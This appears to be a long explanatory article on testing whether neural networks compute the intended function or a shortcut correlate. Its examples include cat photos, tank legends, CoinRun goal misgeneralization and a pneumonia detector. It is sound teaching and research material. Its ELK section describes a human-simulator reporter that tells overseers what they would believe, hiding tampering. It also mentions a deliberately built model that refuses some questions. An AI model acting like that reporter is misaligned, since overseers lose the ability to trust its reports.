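# How to verify that a neural network computes the intended function and not a correlate of it

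## What it means for a network to compute the intended function

A cat detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that reports whether a photograph contains a cat. The network adjusts itself on thousands of example photographs until its answers match people's labels, so nobody has to write down what a cat looks like. It can give the right answer nearly every time without detecting cats. If the people who collected the examples mostly photographed their cats indoors in the evening, lamplight will usually appear with cats in the collection, and a network that responds to lamplight will look like a good cat detector.

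The intended function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the designers want, over all the inputs they care about. Here it is "yes" for photographs with a cat and "no" for the rest. A correlate is a property that accompanies the right answer in the known cases, but that the designers do not want the answer to depend on. Lamplight is a correlate of cats in this collection. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a correlate. Verifying that a network computes the intended function requires ruling out shortcuts, and high accuracy rules out fewer of them than one might think.

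Suppose the designers test the detector on 1,000 photographs it was not trained on, half of which show a cat. Lamplight appears in 480 of the 500 photographs with a cat and in 20 of the 500 without one. The simple rule "lamplight means cat" correctly classifies the 480 lamplit photographs with a cat and the 480 daylight photographs without one, so it is 96% accurate.

Next, the designers collect another 1,000 photographs, again half with cats, but this time half of each group is in lamplight. The rule is right about 250 of the cat photographs and 250 of the others, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The accuracy would be the same if any other share *p* of each group were in lamplight, because the rule would get 500*p* of the cat photographs right and 500(1 − *p*) of the others, which add up to 500.

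The rule's 40 errors on the first 1,000 photographs were already a hint, because they were exactly the 20 cats in daylight and the 20 lamplit scenes without a cat. A detector that recognised cats by their shape but misclassified 40 blurred pictures would also score 96%. Sorting the errors by lighting could distinguish the rule from this detector, but someone would first have to think of lighting, and a photograph has many other properties that might correlate with cats.

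### Networks, training sets and held-out tests

A neural network is a calculation arranged in stages, called layers. The photograph goes in as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the outcome on. The number a unit produces for a given input is called its activation, and so is the list of numbers produced by a group of units. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes the layers of an image network as extracting more and more abstract features. The last layer produces the network's answer.

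Networks that process language usually also contain attention heads, which let the calculation for one word draw on other words in the text. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier word, mixes information from those words in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture to the current word's activations.

Training adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors on a collection of labelled examples, called the training set. Any calculation that reduces these errors will do, whether or not it recognises cats. The network could even memorise the examples one by one. To guard against this, designers normally split their labelled examples at random before training and keep one part for a held-out test, which measures how well the network does on that part. The test catches memorising because the photographs are new to the network. A network that uses the lamplight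 rule can still pass, because a random split puts the same link between lamplight and cats into both parts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) classifies decision rules by where they succeed and fail. Most conceivable rules fail on the training set. Some that fit the training set fail on the held-out test. Among those that pass both, shortcuts fail when conditions change, while the intended rule keeps working. In the paper's example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. So at least three rules pass the held-out test: go by shape, count the white points, or look at the position. People would go by shape, but the network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers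 moved the stars and moons around.

The network's rule is arguably not a mistake, since the training pictures fit all three rules equally well. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder". The designers have to specify the intended function, and they sometimes disagree about it. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* discusses a commercial skin-cancer classifier that rated a spot as more likely to be malignant when a doctor had highlighted it in purple ink. Doctors highlight the spots that worry them, so Branwen argues that the ink may be useful evidence if the classifier is meant to help in clinics where doctors will keep using it. The ink would be a correlate if the classifier were supposed to give an opinion independent of the doctor's.

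### Three claims in one sentence

"The network computes the function" can mean that it produces correct outputs on the tested cases, that it does so on all inputs of interest, or that it produces correct outputs by the intended procedure. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as if it established another.

A held-out test directly measures whether a network is right on the tested cases. If future inputs arise in the same way as the test examples, being right on those cases is also most of what a user needs. A family sorting the rest of the same photo album can use the lamplight rule, which will put about 4% of the pictures in the wrong pile.

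An animal shelter that wants to install the detector on its outdoor cameras needs a stronger claim to hold, that the detector is right on all inputs of interest, which now include cats in daylight. The same goes for a chest X-ray classifier that has to work in hospitals other than the ones that supplied its training images. The definition of the intended function expresses this stronger claim. There are far too many possible photographs to check each one, so the claim always rests on some argument from the checked cases to the unchecked ones. It also depends on which inputs the designers care about. If they cared only about photographs in which every cat is lamplit and everything else is in daylight, the lamplight rule would compute the intended function without error.

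One might still object that a network computes the intended function in the wrong way. This is a claim about its procedure, or mechanism, meaning the internal steps that turn an input into an output. A person can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one after another, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050, and they agree for every other upper limit, so they compute the same function. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about networks and lists the questions for which the difference in procedure matters. Safety auditors want to know whether a hidden mechanism lies behind good behaviour. Interpretability researchers want to know which algorithm a network carries out. Some researchers ask whether an AI system has the internal organisation that theories of consciousness require.

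Most designers, though, care about the procedure because it helps them predict how the network will handle untested inputs. If they could establish that the cat detector uses the outlines of ears and whiskers and does not use lighting, they would have a reason to trust it in daylight before taking any daylight photographs. It might still fail, because daylight could blur the outlines.

A model can give right answers without using the intended procedure, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 puzzles, each showing a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number standing for each colour, and had to write down both their rule and the finished grid. OpenAI's o3,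 with the ability to run code, got 75.6% of the grids right, against 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. But when the researchers read the rules, they found that about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the one the puzzle's designers intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver has to give the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct answer, but its rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by their code numbers, which are arbitrary labels, and take the second smallest.

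These figures have two limitations. The researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, so the human figure is uncertain. Also, a written rule is only the model's description of what it did. The grids matched the written rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, which makes the descriptions believable, but nobody examined the network's internal steps.

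The same experiment also produced the opposite mismatch. Given the puzzles as images, o3 wrote the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It often found the rule but failed to apply it. So neither a low score nor a high one proves whether a model has the intended procedure.

Designers also don't always want a network to use the procedure a person would use. Beger and colleagues mention the search for new patterns in protein sequences, where designers may want a network precisely because it could use a method no human would have thought of. In that case, the claim to check is the second one, that the network is correct on all inputs of interest. Insisting on a humanlike procedure makes more sense when people have to follow the reasoning, or when a test is supposed to measure the reasoning itself, as with these puzzles.

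### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, and Stuart Dreyfus published one version in 1992. The army wanted a network that could spot tanks among trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks and the same wood with tanks partly hidden in it, and trained a network to tell the pictures apart. It also did well on pictures they had kept out of training, but failed completely on photographs they took later. Eventually someone noticed that the first pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the ones with tanks on a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

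Branwen spent years looking for the source of this story and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions contradict each other on almost everything. In the one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told in 2008, the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that the difference lay in how two rolls of film had been developed. In other versions the clue is the angle of the shadows, the tanks are plywood, or the story is set during the Gulf War. Writers who give a reference cite a fairly recent retelling, often Dreyfus's, and the citations go back no further. Dreyfus's article introduced the story as a "legend", but his book of the same year left that word out.

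The story probably started with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that he was its source. Fredkin said that about fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks in pictures, and had suggested afterwards that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. As far as anyone knows, nobody ever tested this. Branwen thinks that people repeated the suggestion until it was being reported as a finding.

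The talk may have been about the work of Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who built a tank recogniser in the early 1960s. Liu (2024) describes how it worked in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*. A filter first turned each photograph into a grid of 32 by 32 black or white points, 24 units processed the grid, and a final unit gave the answer. The filter responded to changes in brightness between neighbouring points and discarded the overall level, so the network could hardly have relied on a picture's overall brightness. It might still have picked up the edges of shadows, but the photographs seem to have been taken in similar light. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no rebuttal ever appeared. It is a guess that Fredkin heard this talk, and he gave his account from memory half a century later. The evidence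 against the usual version of the story is much stronger than the evidence for any one origin.

Branwen also argues that the story is a poor lesson because it makes dataset bias, a real problem, look more common and more damaging than it is. Designers of image networks routinely standardise the brightness of their pictures, or vary it at random during training, and they train on large collections from many cameras and places. Branwen cites a 2011 comparison in which an older type of classifier's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36% on photographs from a different collection, a serious but not total loss. Branwen worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal, a problem that better photographs would not fix.

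Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, so the reassurance about large collections is slightly overstated. Controlled experiments with cat photographs and with lighting confirm that image classifiers will use shortcuts when they are available. In the lighting study, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), the score fell from 96.8 to 64.3, where 50 is chance, once the lighting no longer correlated with the answer.

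The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has described the same problem in his own project to recognise 54 classes of insects, which Branwen lists among the real examples. The specimens lay in vials of alcohol, sorted into boxes by class, and students photographed them one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a picture of which parts of the images it responded to showed that it was relying on the bubbles and not the insects. Dietterich, who knew the tank story, now advises people to randomise the order even when they don't know what they are guarding against.

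## Why agreement on test cases leaves the mechanism open

Test results fit several rival accounts of a network's mechanism equally well, for four reasons. First, many functions agree on any incomplete set of cases. Second, a held-out test set contains the same correlates as the training data. Third, the biases of the training process determine which of the fitting functions the network learns, and these may not favor the function the designers intended. Fourth, even a network that is correct on every possible input could be using any of several procedures. All four claims are true, but each faces a good objection that affects how worried a designer should be.

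### Many functions fit the same cases

A network with ten binary inputs and one binary output has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input combinations. If tests of 1,000 of them all give the right output, each of the 24 untested outputs could still be 0 or 1. That leaves 2²⁴ functions, nearly 16.8 million, that agree with the tests, and only one of them is the intended function.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about scientific evidence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

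Networks are more likely to learn some of the functions that fit their training data than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions of seven binary variables. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

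To find out why, Mingard and colleagues drew a network's weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each draw produced. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. They measured complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of the function's 128 outputs. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened this bias toward simple functions. The networks still fitted the training half perfectly, but they made more mistakes on the other half when the target was simple.

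Counting functions therefore exaggerates the problem, because the 16.8 million candidates are far from equally likely. But a bias towards simple functions only helps if the intended function is simple. The networks did poorly on complex targets, and those with the strong bias most often learned a function simpler than the target. Many shortcuts are also simpler than the intended function.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem may be a warning sign. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a simple solution that passes a held-out test is probably a shortcut. One of the paper's proposals is to train a small network first. If it does well, the dataset may contain a shortcut. This inference is only as reliable as the belief that the task is hard, since for some tasks the intended solution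 is simple.

Goodman also noticed that simplicity depends on vocabulary. He defined "bleen" to apply to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all others if they are green. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the more complicated term, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was to trust the words that people have long used successfully in predictions. An image network has no such history with the word "cat". It starts from pixels, and average brightness is a simple sum of pixel values, while "contains a cat" takes a long description in terms of pixels even though the phrase is short in English.

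### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test can put an upper bound on how often the network is wrong, though it can't rule out, one by one, the other functions the network might be computing. Suppose a network makes no errors on 3,000 randomly drawn cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.1%. The designers can therefore say with 95% confidence, without assuming anything about the mechanism, that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

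The guarantee limits only the average error rate, and only on cases that arise in the same way as the test cases, with the same correlates. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a cat in daylight and the detector misses every one of these, it would still get through 3,000 random photographs without an error about 74% of the time. Where half of all photographs show cats in daylight, it would be wrong at least half the time.

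There is good evidence that held-out accuracy still helps predict accuracy under other conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on ordinary test sets and on shifted ones, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better on the ordinary test generally did better on the shifted one too, across different designs, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker in some cases, such as certain artificial image corruptions and a dataset of tissue slides.

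This correlation is a reason to prefer the model with the higher score, but it does not show that the score will carry over, because every model could lose 20 points without changing the correlation. The correlation can also turn negative, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed on a set of coloured digits when many of the training labels were wrong and the models fitted them all. Stopping the training before the models had fitted the wrong labels kept it positive.

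Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets is often a product of averaging. Within widely used shifted test sets, they found groups of images, sometimes more than half of the set, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They searched for these groups, and a search through many images will turn up some by chance. But they also found that the images in a group had related content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

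### Fifty networks with the same score

Miller and colleagues compared models of different quality, but a designer often needs to know what to expect from models with the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

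D'Amour and colleagues then gave the copies stress tests, which probe how a model behaves under a particular change. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, roughly twenty times that on the ordinary test. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted photographs. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers about 51% of the time, compared with about 25% on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects. Some of that disagreement is between two wrong answers, since the copies were right on only about 26% of the unusual photographs.

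Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina performed alike on the ordinary test, but their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

The lamplight detector has a different problem. Using lamplight improves its performance on the training data, so retraining it with a new seed would probably produce the same fault. In the underspecified case, a different seed can produce a different fault, or none. Designers can therefore look for underspecification by training a network several times and comparing the copies on altered inputs, but if the copies agree, they might all have learned the same shortcut.

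Larger models may depend less on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The models first became much more alike, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, except for the small ones, which never did. Larger models converged again faster. The study measured agreement on general text, not under stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a much larger image model, pretrained on 300 million images, and its accuracy on low-contrast photographs still varied across seeds about twenty times as much as its ordinary accuracy.

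### Which of two features a network picks up

Some of these differences arise by chance, but networks also have systematic biases toward certain features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

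One study trained networks on artificial datasets with two features. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was no more reliable. The shortcut was then amplified to make it more available. Even an ideal statistical classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so the study measured how much more the networks relied on it than the ideal classifier did. With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the shortcut even though the core feature was more reliable. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a network also relied more on the circle when it was larger, even when the square's colour was more reliable. This may be why networks so often use the backgrounds of photographs, which usually take up more space than the objects in front of them.

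Hermann and colleagues found hardly any of this bias in linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units introduced it, and deeper networks had more. So the bias comes partly from the type of network, and designers can't remove it just by making the core feature more predictive than the shortcut.

Researchers need a way to measure a feature's "availability" before training, because otherwise the word could just mean whatever networks happen to pick up. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd number of ones, and treats larger groups as less available. The paper notes that the measures in use, such as how well a simple classifier can read a feature from an untrained network, all reflect how much information it takes to describe the feature. They should usually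 agree, except on specially constructed functions.

Another candidate is the share of the variation among inputs that a feature accounts for. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks had to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, where 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high ones were green. Colour alone accounted for about 25% of the variation in the pixels, and the paper argues that networks learn such high-variance features early in training.

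### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

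The agent might also have learned to go to the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so the critic and the policy that chose the agent's actions had learned different correlates.

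More varied training data can fix this. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. But designers have to know which correlate to vary, and the amount of variation needed differs from task to task. In a maze where the reward was always somewhere near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the location until that region was quite large.

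In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. An ordinary agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that just moves right while jumping at random. Their method constructed two candidate goals from unlabelled pictures of the new levels. A person then chose between them, which supplied the information that the training levels had lacked. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary, and people at the company that developed it helped run the test, so others can't easily check the result.

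A low score after such a change might mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or that it has become incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates these explanations by scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal, which the researchers never rewarded. The agents that failed at the intended goal scored well on the wrong one, so they had kept their skills.

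Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, then tested which of two objects each agent reached first. Here, shape generally mattered more than colour. The two studies used different objects and training conditions, so a preference measured in one setting may not hold in another.

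Within a single setting, Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some attraction to the first, and swapping the order could change their final preferences considerably. The latest training data is therefore not enough to predict which of the functions that fit it a network has learned.

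When two behaviours earn the same reward, training can still favour the one that started with more weight. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of ready-made behaviours. Behaviour *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which is proportional to *e* raised to an adjustable score, and earns an average reward *rᵢ*. If the mixture earns *R* on average, training changes the score of behaviour *i* at the rate *wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *R*). When two behaviours *i* and *j* share the highest reward *r*, the gap between their scores changes at the rate (*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*)(*r* − *R*). As long as some worse behaviour remains in the mixture, *r* is greater than *R*, so the behaviour that started with more weight extends its lead.

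Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model to demonstrate an extreme case. They taught it to answer questions marked "A" while refusing those marked "B", and also to do the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions marked "B". Because they designed the model to fail, the experiment shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

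### Right on every input

Suppose someone checks all 1,024 inputs of a network with ten binary inputs and finds every answer correct. This settles which function the network computes on those inputs, but not how it computes it. If the right answer is 1 whenever the input contains an odd number of ones, the network could be counting the ones or looking up the answer in a table of 1,024 stored answers.

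The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine stores a list of every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds one that begins with what the two sides have typed so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine could converse as well as a person without being intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

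No one could build this machine, since the list would have more entries than the universe has particles. Block needed it to be possible only in principle, but the practical limit is useful to someone studying a real network. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to 20 digits, far too many for any network to store, so a network that adds such numbers reliably must be exploiting some regularity. A network's size can therefore rule out a complete table, but it can't rule out the many compact procedures, some of which mix stored answers with calculation. Training can produce networks that behave identically but have different internals.

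Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that examining a network's internals would not solve. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. He asks what makes it true that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 meant plus and not quus. A network is an easier case in one respect, because its weights determine its output for 68 + 57 and anyone can run it to check. But if the output is 5, nothing in the weights makes that an error, since it is wrong only because the designers wanted addition.

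### If the outputs are right, does the mechanism matter?

If designers knew that a network's outputs were right on all inputs of interest, they could ignore its mechanism for most purposes. Machine learning researchers often take a similar view of correlates. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how they typically call a correlation spurious because it fails to hold at test time or in new conditions. By that standard, relying on a correlate that always holds does no harm.

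"The outputs are right" usually means that they were right when someone checked. If the designers can draw random cases from the setting where they will use the network, more testing is often more useful than studying the mechanism. An animal shelter with an image detector, for example, could label 3,000 pictures from its own outdoor cameras and get a guarantee about the error rate that a study of the detector's layers could not easily match. Testing becomes less practical when errors have to be very rare, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in a million goes wrong takes about three million random cases without an error. Testing also doesn't help with conditions that nobody can sample yet. Evidence about the mechanism is most useful in these two situations.

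### When the judges can be fooled

Sometimes people can't tell whether an answer is right. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and its internal activations may contain facts that the cameras don't show, such as that a thief has tampered with a camera. The designers want to train a reporter, an additional component that answers questions like "is the diamond still there?" People supply the training labels by watching the videos.

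At least two reporters would fit these labels. The direct translator reports what the system internally represents about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. When the judges are right, both give the same answer. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

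The correlate here is what a judge would believe, which is harder to deal with than the position of a coin. The researchers could move the coin because they knew where it was, but these labels are the judges' beliefs, so the correlate matches the label in every training case. If the judges make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

The designers could stage some thefts themselves and label the videos correctly. This would catch a reporter that imitates a naive viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who knows about the staged tricks. Christiano and colleagues go through a series of richer training sets and argue that none of them solves the problem. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions, describes a proposal that considers two worlds with identical camera pictures, where the diamond is safe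 in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers differ, though those answers could still be false.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judges of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and once it is trained, asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern from imperfect judges to a perfect one, but the training labels don't determine how it will do that.

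In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent if its feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour and the strategy does not distinguish between equally capable agents. This holds even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates the evaluation could do equally well. One of their examples is a weather reporter trained on measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The designers can check its answers about these, but have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't directly reward true answers about it.

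Friedl and colleagues prove that training is not guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but it could still produce one most of the time. How often it does depends on which of the two kinds of agent training favours, which the theorem leaves open. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that use information about the agent's internal activations in addition to its answers.

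## Shortcuts, and tests that separate them from the intended feature

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes held-out tests but fails when conditions change. To find out whether a network has learned one, its designers therefore need a second test, with inputs on which the intended feature and the correlate imply different answers.

Overfitting, data leakage and adversarial examples can also make a network look better than it is, but they need different checks. An overfitted network, such as one that has memorised its training examples, fails a held-out test, whereas a network that relies on a shortcut passes.

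Data leakage means that information about the test cases has got into the training data. For example, the chest X-ray collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contains 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. If researchers split the images at random, many patients end up in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well on the test partly by recognising people. Splitting by patient fixes this but doesn't remove a shortcut, because the correlate accompanies the answer in new patients too.

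Adversarial examples are inputs altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a particular network fail. A network that relies on a shortcut can fail on ordinary, unaltered inputs. The two problems overlap because adversarial alterations change patterns that predict the label in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

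Defining shortcuts by their test results misses some of them. Some correlates accompany the right answer almost everywhere, so a rule that relies on them can pass tests on new data from many places, even though the designers don't want the answer to depend on them. For verification, it is safer to define a shortcut by what the rule relies on, and to treat a failed test as evidence of one.

### Making the two rules disagree

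In the lamplight example, only the 40 photographs that the rule gets wrong can distinguish a cat detector from a lamplight detector. A useful test consists of enough cases like these to measure the difference.

Psychologists who study animals have long needed such tests. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by the colours of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

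Researchers can also make the shortcut and the intended feature conflict within a single image. In the best-known cue-conflict test, a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but the standard image networks that Geirhos and colleagues describe classified it as an elephant. Texture outweighed shape in these networks, though they may still have had some information about shape.

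Texture is a more relevant clue than lamplight for recognizing a cat, since fur is part of what makes a cat look like a cat. The networks went wrong by treating texture as sufficient. Someone also has to decide that "cat" is the right answer for a picture with a cat's shape and a different texture. Geirhos and colleagues require a good test to have a well-defined intended answer, which rules out white noise. They also want tests that most current models do poorly on. That makes sense for a public benchmark, but a designer checking one network also learns something when it passes.

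Researchers can rewrite text examples so that the correlate no longer helps. BERT, a language model from 2018, did well at picking the right line of argument in one dataset, partly because the word "not" often indicated the answer. On a version without such cues, its accuracy fell to chance.

Another method is occlusion, which means covering the part of the input that contains the intended feature. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, describe an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers did as well as before. Those classifiers must have been able to use something outside the lungs. A fall in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because an X-ray with a blank patch looks unlike anything in the training data, and a network might fail for that reason alone.

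### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Designers can also test on data from another source, where the correlate may no longer accompany the answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

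In the training data, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH were pneumonia cases. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73), and the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% of draws, both images come from the same hospital system, and the rule is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

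A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A network trained to do this identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place a metal token in the image to show which side is which, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But removing them would not have helped much, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

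To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Every set had the same overall pneumonia rate, about 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai images | AUC on Indiana images |
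|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. Unequal rates raised its score inside those hospitals but not outside them. The outside scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the pattern in the inside scores is clear. That pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because the Indiana images differ from the others in many ways besides the rate of disease.

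The score of 0.931 seems to have overstated the network's ability from the start. On images from a single source, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The network therefore seems to have performed about as well in Indiana as it had before, despite the drop to 0.815. Designers can sometimes detect such inflation without outside data by scoring each source separately.

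### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

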